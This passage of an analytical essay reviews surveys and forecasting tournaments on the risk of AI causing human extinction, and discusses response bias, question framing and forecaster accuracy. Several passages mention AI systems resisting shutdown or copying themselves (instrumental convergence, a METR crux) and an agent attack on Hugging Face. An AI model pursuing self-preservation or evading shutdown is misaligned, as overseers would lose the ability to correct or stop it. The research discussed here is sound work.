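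The median is better for describing a typical researcher, since a few extreme answers can't move it much. Somebody who thought each researcher was equally likely to be right, and knew nothing else, would use the mean. Half of the researchers gave 5% or more, but many headlines in January 2024 said that researchers think there is a 5% chance, which wrongly suggests that they agree.

Most participants were also hopeful. About 68% thought that machines better than people at every task were more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones. But 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. The median probability was 10% for an extremely good outcome and 5% for an extremely bad one. Researchers with no company to promote therefore commonly express the mixture of hope and fear that sounds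 odd from a chief executive.

The researchers agreed much more about safety research than about the pace of AI progress. About 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. When asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one.

### How well the answers have aged

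The participants answered when GPT-4 was new, and some of their forecasts have already proved too slow. They expected AI to take 27 years to reach a 50% chance of solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics without human help. Less than three years later, an OpenAI model refuted the 80-year-old conjecture about distances between points in a plane.

The earlier rounds give little reason to think that the same people would now estimate a higher risk, because researchers can apparently change their minds about the speed of AI without changing them much about the danger. Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which researchers saw an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years closer. The medians on the two extinction questions that appeared in both years did not change, and the means changed by about one percentage point or less, in opposite directions. The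 mean for "extremely bad" outcomes fell from 14% to 9%.

A fourth round took place in 2024. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, wrote that the results were "coming soon". More than a year later, Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, still used the 2023 answers to represent AI researchers. Newer surveys of experts asked different questions, so they cannot show whether opinion has shifted since 2023.

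### What worries researchers most

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to asking for such a probability at all. They think the question treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and hides how varied and uncertain their opinions are. In June and July 2024, their team at University College London (UCL) sent a survey to 99,516 authors of recent AI papers and got 4,260 usable responses.

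The UCL sample is larger than AI Impacts', but it is a smaller fraction of the people invited. O'Donovan and colleagues report a 7.6% response rate, which counts everyone who started the survey, but only about 4% of those invited gave usable responses. Roughly 5% of those invited completed the UCL survey, compared with 14% for AI Impacts. The UCL team offered no payment.

One question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", drew written answers from 3,718 people. The team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% of the answers were categorized as existential risk, fewer than the 5.1% that were complaints about hype.

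The 3.4% for existential risk depends on how the team divided the categories. It counted alignment and control (4.0% of answers), advanced AI (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%) separately. The four categories together make up at most 10.4% of answers, and less if some answers fell into more than one. Not all of these answers were about a catastrophe. One under alignment and control was about using AI for important decisions without knowing whether it shares people's interests. The share of researchers whose greatest worry was a loss of control or something worse is therefore somewhere between 3% and 10%.

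Karanam answers the question in her title, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, with "Our survey suggests not". She sorted most of the responses and acknowledges that more people worried about control or alignment than the 3% figure shows. Her answer still goes too far, because the survey asked people for their greatest worry, and they may have had others.

This is also why the UCL result and the 5% median can both be right. A researcher might see a 5% chance that AI eventually destroys humanity and a 90% chance that fake videos will disrupt the next election. She would put the probability of extinction at 5%, but if asked what worries her most, she may well say fake videos, because they are more likely and will arrive sooner. There is a sign of the same pattern in the 2023 survey, where 86% of participants thought the spread of false information deserved substantial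 or extreme concern.

The UCL survey indicates that few researchers put extinction first, which a median cannot show. Someone who sincerely sees a 5% chance of extinction might be expected to do so, because it is so much worse than anything else on the list. Perhaps researchers do not take their own numbers very seriously, or they care more about harms that are close and that they can act on. The two samples also differ, because UCL invited people who apply AI in other sciences and social scientists who study it, as well as the kind of specialist who publishes at the leading AI conferences.

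Among the UCL participants, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, although the survey did not define the term. Of those who agreed, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not.

### Tools and agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind experts' estimates of existential risk. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading conference, and 111 took part. The participants, two-thirds of them academics, rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

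The ratings formed two clusters. In one, people expected future AI to be a tool without goals of its own, and they tended to think that they could switch it off and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. In the other, people thought of advanced AI as an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself, and they wanted technical researchers to be concerned about catastrophe. LeCun and Yudkowsky would fit easily into opposite clusters, but many ordinary researchers fell between them. Overall, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that people overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

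Field also asked participants how well they knew certain terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to avoid shutdown. Only 21% knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

Those who knew the term were somewhat less likely to think the risks were overstated. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and the causation could run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. People can also know the idea without knowing the term. About half of the participants (51%) expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, far more than knew the term well.

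Field's experiment gives his explanation little support. Participants read one of four short passages, chosen at random, and then rated the same statements again. Three passages warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to show that the reading had made a difference. A few minutes of reading is a weak test of what a thorough education would do. Still, sceptics apparently need more than a quick introduction to the argument before they change their minds.

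### Asking people who work on the problem

In February 2026 the organisers of a summit for leaders in the field of existential risk surveyed attendees beforehand, asking how likely humanity was to go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5%, which was the median in the 2023 survey, to 95%.

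Selection accounts for much of the difference. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% is unlikely to spend a career trying to prevent it, and so is unlikely to be invited. The attendees have probably thought about the question for longer than most conference authors, which is a reason to listen to them, but it is impossible to tell from their average how much reflects what they have learned and how much reflects the beliefs that brought them into the field. The question also did not mention AI, so their answers could include other dangers, such as nuclear war, which one attendee had in mind.

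Respondents who gave high estimates did not always fear rogue AI. Forty-three of the 59 wanted their community to put more effort into preventing people from using AI to seize power. On average, the 59 leaned slightly towards spending less on the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI, though this leaning came almost entirely from those who expected AGI later.

Surveys also differ in whom they count as experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on 272 experts, 99% of whom had worked on AI risk for at least two years. Such a panel should know the subject, but it leaves out most of the people who build AI, and only nine members worked at a frontier AI company. The 2023 survey instead covered people who knew how AI systems work, but only about 10% of them had a particular interest in the social effects of machines smarter than people.

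### The researchers who did not answer

*Non-response bias* is the error that occurs when people who answer a survey have different views from those who don't. Suppose 300 of a field's 1,000 researchers are worried about extinction. If 25% of the worried researchers reply and 11% of the others do, the survey collects 75 answers from worried researchers and 77 from the others. The response rate is 15%, and about half of the answers come from worried researchers, although they make up only 30% of the field.

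Surveys of AI researchers may not represent the field if many of those invited do not reply. For an earlier survey, reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom wrote to prominent researchers that the results would reflect the field's views only "if we get nearly everybody to express their opinion". In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 85% of the researchers reached did not reply. About 41% of participants put the risk at 10% or more on one version of the question. Without assumptions about those who did not reply, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 6% to 91%.

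The realistic range is much narrower, because there is some evidence about who did not answer. The invitation to Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) did not mention risk, which weakens the most obvious worry, raised in a reader's comment, that researchers who do not care about AI risk may never have opened the survey. Of those who began, 95% finished, so few people quit when the questions about extinction appeared. Grace calculates that even if the least concerned 5% had dropped out and another 5% had skipped the question, the median would still have been 5%.

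The best evidence on whether extra replies from worried people skewed the results comes from participants who had given the social effects of very advanced AI little or no thought. They had no strong interest in the subject to draw them in, and their median was also 5%, compared with 9% among those who had thought about it a lot. Extra replies from worried people may therefore have raised the mean, but they probably did not create the 5% median. This check cannot detect people who stayed away because they consider such forecasts worthless. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who had declined to take part for their reasons. Only twelve gave them, far too few to settle the matter, and two of those objected to the likely consequences of this kind of research.

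Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) because she does not usually do extra work for strangers. She told Scientific American that busy senior people might be missing from the results (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). She was partly right, since researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average. But their views were much the same, with 59% giving at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 58% of all participants. Among people with 20 or more years in their field, the share was 48%.

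### Did the questions lead people to their answers?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey questions and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American that many were written from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He particularly disliked being told to assume that somebody would build a machine better than people at every task, an assumption not every researcher accepts.

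That assumption could raise the answers to the fourth question in the table, since it removes the possibility that such machines never arrive. But it cannot explain the main result, because the three direct questions about extinction do not contain it, and participants gave higher figures on those. About half of the participants also answered questions about more ordinary dangers, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey first mentioned extinction.

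His broader complaint is harder to answer, because every version of the question asked for the probability of extinction and so presented it as something worth estimating. Far fewer people mentioned extinction when UCL let them choose which subjects to raise. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam who took part in the survey and later regretted it, complained that it did not explain how AI would kill everyone. But the one version that named a cause got the highest estimates, so more detail might have raised the figures further.

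Grace defends the survey for showing that some people who work in AI are worried about extinction, when people used to assume that none were. She does not consider the numbers reliable forecasts. Whether the true median is 3% or 8% does not matter much for her purpose, but it matters more for a government deciding how much to spend on prevention. Dietterich is right that most participants probably did not do a careful risk analysis before answering.

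### What does "5%" mean?

The survey combined extinction and disempowerment, which are different outcomes. Grace accepts that this is a limitation. She wanted to include futures that would effectively be the end of humanity even if some people survived, so nobody can tell how much of each answer refers to everyone dying. She suspects it may be a small part, because several participants wrote about other kinds of disaster in their comments. The median for extinction alone can't be higher than the median for both outcomes together, so it is at most 5% on the basic question. Headlines that call 5% the chance of AI wiping out humanity overstate what the researchers said.

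Another suspicion is that people who are not used to small probabilities write "5%" when they mean something tiny, such as one in a million. There is some evidence for this from a different study, where people who had to answer in the form "1 in X" gave drastically lower figures. AI Impacts replies that someone who believed in a one-in-a-million risk and felt obliged to give a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. The large answers are also difficult to explain this way, since about four in ten participants or more wrote at least 10%. These points answer the suspicion well, but they do not show that the same people would still say 5% after a week's thought.

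### The same question for 241 language models

On 6 November 2026 Julian Kauk, a researcher at the University of Jena in Germany, put the basic question from the 2023 survey, word for word, to 241 language models from 33 developers. He ran it five times at each setting and averaged the results. The models' median was 10%, between the researchers' median and their mean. The models' answers varied much less than the researchers' did. The middle 90% ran from 3.5% to 15.8% for the models and from 0% to 70% for the researchers.

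Kauk also asked the models to choose the most likely cause of such a disaster from four options. They chose a loss of control over AI in 88% of answers and almost never chose malicious use. The UCL researchers had named malicious use more often than anything else, but as a general worry rather than as a cause of extinction.

These should not be counted as 241 new expert opinions, because many of the answers may draw on the same sources. Language models learn from collections of text that overlap from one developer to another and may well include the 2023 survey and articles about it. About 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Developers also train their models to answer sensitive questions in a measured way, which may make the figures more moderate.

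The statistics can make the models' agreement look more impressive than it is. Their figures have a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points. If their errors were independent, the average of 241 figures would be accurate to within about 0.3 points (4.6 divided by the square root of 241). But if all the models inherited the same mistake from the same text, adding more models would not reduce it, so the average may be a very poor measure of the risk even though it precisely measures what language models answer.

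Two of Kauk's results might suggest that the models do more than repeat an average. First, more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher figures, with a typical estimate rising from 7% for the cheapest models to about 13% for the most expensive. Second, newer models agreed with each other more closely. Kauk thinks advanced models may have begun to draw on some knowledge of their own abilities, but he points out that newer models may simply share more of their training data. He proposes testing this by removing the published estimates from a model's training data and seeing whether it still gives a similar answer.

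## What do forecasters predict, and why do they disagree?

In the largest forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, held in 2022, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave it 3%. Participants debated for four months, with prizes for good reasoning, but the gap hardly narrowed. In the spring of 2026, the median expert on a larger panel put the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow until 2030, and at 10% if it is rapid.

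### What a panel adds to a survey

The researchers who took AI Impacts' 2023 survey spent about 16 minutes on it and were not selected for their skill at prediction. Organisers of forecasting panels try to include people who have shown that skill. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) defines a superforecaster as someone who finished in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, or who later did very well on a public forecasting site. Most of the superforecasters' tested predictions were about politics or economics and came due within about two years.

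Panel organisers usually ask for written reasons too, and they can repeat a question to see who has changed their mind. They also define each outcome precisely enough that people can later check whether it happened. The definition can matter more than the choice of experts. In the 272-person survey of AI risks, the experts gave 18 of 24 risks a more than 10% chance of catastrophic results within five years if nobody acts. "Catastrophic" there could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses (University of Queensland, 2026). In the forecasts below, a global catastrophe is the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, which today would be over 800 million people.

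Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to reward the forecasters who were right, so the organisers of the 2022 tournament used *reciprocal scoring* for distant questions. Each forecaster also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would answer, and those who came closest scored highest. The hope is that people who weigh evidence well can also predict what other careful people will conclude, but the method may reward people who simply know how the other forecasters think.

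### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the others were experts, mostly on particular dangers such as AI, nuclear war or disease. They wrote forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

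| AI causes | By | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Global catastrophe | 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Global catastrophe | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction | 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

For this table, "extinction" includes a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. Both groups thought most AI catastrophes would not cause extinction. The superforecasters rated extinction by 2100 about a fifth as likely as catastrophe, and the experts rated it a quarter as likely. The two groups therefore disagreed more about whether a catastrophe would happen than about how deadly it would be.

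The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4% versus 2.13%). But they thought AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction (0.38% versus 0.074%).

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, summarises the teams' arguments. Forecasters with low estimates pointed out that millions of people live in very remote places, and that hunting them down would take an AI a lot of effort for little gain. They also expected people to defend themselves, perhaps with AI's help. Forecasters with high estimates listed engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains, and noted that an AI might need to succeed only once. They added that it might also kill people as a side effect, by using up resources they need or by making the Earth too cold to live on. The argument about remote places is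 a good one against a deliberate campaign of killing, but much weaker against side effects that reach the whole planet.

They also disagreed about whether AI that powerful would arrive in time, but this explains only part of the gap. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, defining AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or transform the economy as deeply. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The ratio between the two medians fell from about nine to six.

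The groups agreed more about what to do. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the threats, both gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters may have thought that extinction from AI was unlikely but that too little money was going into preventing it.

### Why the gap stayed open

The tournament's report, *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023), calls it puzzling that people with a financial reason to persuade each other exchanged millions of words without converging. The journal version, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), suggests that people mostly looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, because the right answer would not come soon enough to embarrass them. As evidence, it reports that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant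 future but not for the next few years. That pattern would also fit an honest belief that the danger begins later. The paper also reports that the worried participants overestimated how worried everybody else was, which is stronger evidence because it suggests that they had not fully taken in what the others thought.

Participants who commented on the announcement had more practical explanations. One doubted that written comment threads suited such a complicated subject. Another recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, and by then he had forgotten the details. A reader noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, which left many arguments with only one side.

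The experts were also an unusual group, since about 42% of them had attended a meeting of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruists have long taken AI risk seriously, so this may have raised the experts' estimates. However, their 3% for extinction is below the 5% that conference authors later gave for extinction or similar disempowerment.

Forecasters who did well at reciprocal scoring tended to give lower estimates. The top fifth of the AI experts, only five people, had a median estimate of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, below the superforecasters' 0.38%. Hadshar adds that superforecasters scored better than experts overall because they were better at predicting the estimates of other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known. They were no better at predicting experts' estimates. The scores are therefore weak evidence that low estimates are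 right.

### One in thirty million

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, it asked people from the same sample to give the chance as "1 in X" and showed them ten examples for comparison, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time the median was 1 in 30 million. Since 2% is 1 in 50, the median had fallen by a factor of 600,000.

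The follow-up both changed the format and supplied the examples, so either could explain the different answers. Somebody who writes 1% or 2% to mean "very unlikely" may pick something near the bottom of a list that runs down to 1 in 10 million. Most people probably had no number in mind until someone asked for one. One reader of the announcement sensibly suggested testing the two changes separately, by giving some people the rare examples as percentages and others a list of more common events as odds.

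An institute employee wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but thought it had probably influenced the tournament's forecasters less. The table offers some support for this. The superforecasters put extinction by 2030 at 0.0001%, or one in a million, so the percentage format did not stop them from giving a tiny number. The effect on AI experts is harder to guess, because someone can know a lot about neural networks but have little practice with small probabilities.

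### Eight weeks with the other side

In April and May 2023 the institute held a smaller, more intensive discussion. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were all experts. The organisers found them through the effective altruism movement and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

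The sceptics and the worried group estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this narrowly, as extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for a million years. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive and the economy running would not count. During the study, the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%, which was still more than 160 times as high.

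Lack of effort does not explain the disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. Rosenberg and colleagues judged that each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. One of the best would close the gap between the sceptics and the worried group by only about 5% on average. One strong crux was whether METR, or a similar group, would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid shutdown. The sceptics put little trust in theoretical arguments but said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their views. The worried group would become somewhat less worried if years passed without such a finding.

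Arithmetic limits how much any single crux could narrow the disagreement. A sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% might raise it to 1% after a particular finding, but give that finding only a 5% chance. To be consistent, she must then lower her estimate to about 0.05% if the finding does not come, because 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 0.05% is roughly 0.1%. If she expected her estimate to end up near 20%, it should already be much closer to 20%.

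The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in 2026 did demonstrate dangerous behaviour, but it did not show that the agents could survive attempts to shut them down. It would be useful to know whether the same 11 sceptics have changed their views.

The groups agreed more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work. The sceptics also gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. That list of outcomes is much broader than the one for 2100, so the similar figures do not show that the groups agreed about extinction. They still disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median date of 2045 for the worried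 group and 2450 for the sceptics.

Much of the disagreement seems to come from different starting assumptions. The sceptics began with the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group began with the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after a more intelligent species, humans, arrived. The worried group was also more willing to trust an argument with many steps.

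Readers debated this last difference under the summary of the study. One argued that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one's failure to persuade people with good records should count against it. Another replied that anyone predicting something unprecedented has to rely on theory. A third noticed that the worried group began its own summary by saying that survival "requires many things to go right", a point missing from the sceptics' account of that group's position. Each side apparently thinks the other is counting on a long chain of events. If that is right, the two groups may have understood each other less well than their summaries suggested.

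### The panel of 2026

In June 2025 the institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys 339 experts, about 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public roughly once a month. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people who work in the AI industry.

Two surveys in the early summer of 2026 covered AI's dangers and benefits under the same two scenarios for 2030. AI is only a capable assistant to human workers if progress is slow, but can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks if progress is rapid. The figures on danger come from the ninth survey wave, summarised in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The figures on health come from the tenth, reported in the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without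 Happiness*.

| Median expert forecast | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a global catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI causes a global catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI causes a global catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
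| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

The 2% and 10% figures are conditional forecasts, so neither is the panel's overall estimate. Both optimists and pessimists wrote that rapid progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. The median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% if progress is rapid, and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI.

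The tournament's AI experts put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, without assuming rapid progress. LEAP's median expert gives a lower chance even when assuming rapid progress. This may well be because LEAP has many more experts from outside the study of AI risk.

Some forecasters thought that smaller disasters would push governments to act before one killed a tenth of humanity. Most of the panel expects a smaller disaster. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. They most often expected it to come from a cyberattack or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. They saw an even chance that such an event, if it happens, would happen by 2035, which implies about a 31% chance by that date for the experts. The threshold is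 low, since a single airliner crash can kill more than 50 people, so the 62% doesn't mean that most experts expect anything close to extinction.

Experts and superforecasters also gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban did not count because the models were already public. Forecasters who expected a restriction to come late thought companies would voluntarily hold back dangerous models, leaving governments less to do.

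The benefits in the table are large, but forecasters doubted that everyone would share them. About 2.5 million people died of tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2023, and many forecasters blamed poverty and weak health systems more than a lack of drugs. If AI advanced rapidly, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050, more than twice their recent rate. Developing economies would grow by close to 6%, about as fast as in the 2000s. Whether AI advanced slowly or rapidly, forecasters expected the world's average life satisfaction to rise only from 5.44 out of 10 in 2025 to about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040.

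Forecasters had already raised their expectations of AI that spring. In the eighth wave, the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists again rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between them. Events seem to have changed forecasters' expectations more than months of argument did in 2022, although the 2022 argument was about extinction and involved some different people.

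Even so, their dates for AGI remain much later than company leaders' dates. LEAP defines AGI as an affordable commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals on nearly all tasks in every mainly non-physical job. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree it existed before 2100. Assuming they would agree, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

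### A forecast about other forecasters

To get a single estimate of AI's danger from LEAP's forecasts, readers would need to know how likely slow and rapid progress are. The experts predicted what percentage of LEAP's panellists would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario best matched what had happened, and the average expert's answer was 23%. The institute's first report, in November 2025, described this as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, although the experts had not been asked for that probability.

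A share of votes is different from a probability. An election forecaster may expect a candidate to win 55% of the vote and put her chance of winning at 90%. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), an online critique, raised this objection, and the pseudonymous blogger titotal worked through the consequences in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. In an example adapted from titotal's numbers, an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario if it happens, and 20% to choose it by mistake if it does not. Her best forecast of the vote is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. An expert who answers 23% could therefore believe that the chance of rapid progress is much lower than 23%.

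At least one superforecaster later admitted answering the simpler question by mistake. Others probably made the same mistake, because the scenarios took up more than three pages and the question did not reappear at the end. Nobody can now tell which question each person answered.

The institute corrected the wording of its report. It explained that it had asked about votes so that it could score the forecasters, since anyone can count votes but people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been. That is a good reason to ask about votes, but titotal is right that the institute should also have asked the experts what they believed. The error concerned one of 18 questions, and the forecasts of catastrophe do not depend on it.

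The original critic also objected that the "slow" scenario was already ambitious, since it included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher, though slowly and with occasional help. If the critic is right, the 2% in the table applies to a world where AI advances a good deal further, not one where it stalls.

### Does a good record count?

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and that both did far better than members of the public. But the typical individual did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. Taking the median of everybody's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, which is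 a reason to quote medians instead of the most striking individual forecasts.

The superforecasters did badly on AI. The institute looked at the probabilities each group had given to the actual results on three tests of AI models, and to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. On average, the superforecasters had given these outcomes a 9.7% chance and the experts 24.6%. For the Olympiad alone, the superforecasters had given 2.3% and the experts 8.6%.

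If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios of the two groups' probabilities would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But all four depend on how quickly language models improved, and if they amount to a single surprise, they favour the experts' view by a factor of only about two to four. Both groups also expected green technology to advance faster than it did, so the experts may have been more hopeful about technology in general.

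Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and sits on LEAP, found the same pattern in more recent forecasts. His *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares 18 months of predictions with what had happened by October 2026. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd includes his own mistakes, such as expecting AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. Models had reached 94% by September.

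LEAP's own questions have become outdated just as quickly. In its first waves, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, among the hardest in mathematics, by 2040. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. In the spring of 2026, the experts predicted that by the end of the year AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. METR had already measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

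Some forecasts were accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that in a different survey, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, which was almost exactly right, although the forecasters underestimated AI's hacking skills by 20 percentage points. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic growth so far. The superforecasters' assumption that the world changes slowly has led them to forecast the economy well but underestimate progress in AI models.

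Forecasters who underestimated the speed of AI progress did not necessarily underestimate the risk of extinction. If their low risk estimates depended on slow progress, they should raise them. LEAP's experts gave a risk five times as high for 2100 if progress is rapid. But the sceptics in the 2023 study put the risk of existential catastrophe at about 0.1%, even though they already thought very capable AI was 90% likely by 2100. An AI's high score on a mathematics test does not refute their reasons, which were that AI was unlikely to develop dangerous goals or be able to kill everyone, and that society would respond in time.

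The tournament offers a more direct test of whether good forecasters are more or less worried. When the institute divided participants into four groups by short-term accuracy, it found no significant relationship between accuracy and estimates of any long-term risk. Short-term accuracy therefore gives no reason to favor either 0.38% or 3%. This could change as more questions are resolved, but most of those resolved so far were about things like test scores and the cost of hydrogen, which are very different from human extinction.

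Many more of the tournament's questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written about superintelligence for decades, will say by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the superforecasters will have underestimated AI again, but neither group's forecast of extinction will have been properly tested.

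## What does the public think, and how do polls measure it?

Three weeks after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues in a poll from the start of that summer (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

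These results are compatible, because people can worry about something they think is unlikely, or think it's likely without wanting politicians to deal with it first. Pollsters ask separate questions about worry, estimated likelihood, priority and support for policies, but headline writers often treat the answer to one as the answer to all of them.

### The main American polls of 2026

The most careful pollsters choose whom to ask. *AP-NORC*, a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, recruits its panel from randomly selected households. It contacts them by post, email and telephone and sends interviewers to their homes, according to its *Survey Methodology* (2026). AP-NORC's September poll, which Labow (2026) summarises in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, had a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points.

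YouGov (2026) instead polls people who have signed up to take surveys, and weights their answers to match the population by age, race, education, past votes and other traits. In its spring poll the weights ran from about 0.05 to 5, so one respondent could count roughly a hundred times as much as another. Weighting can correct for having too few older people in a sample, but not for a difference nobody has measured, such as a fondness for technology among people who like online surveys.

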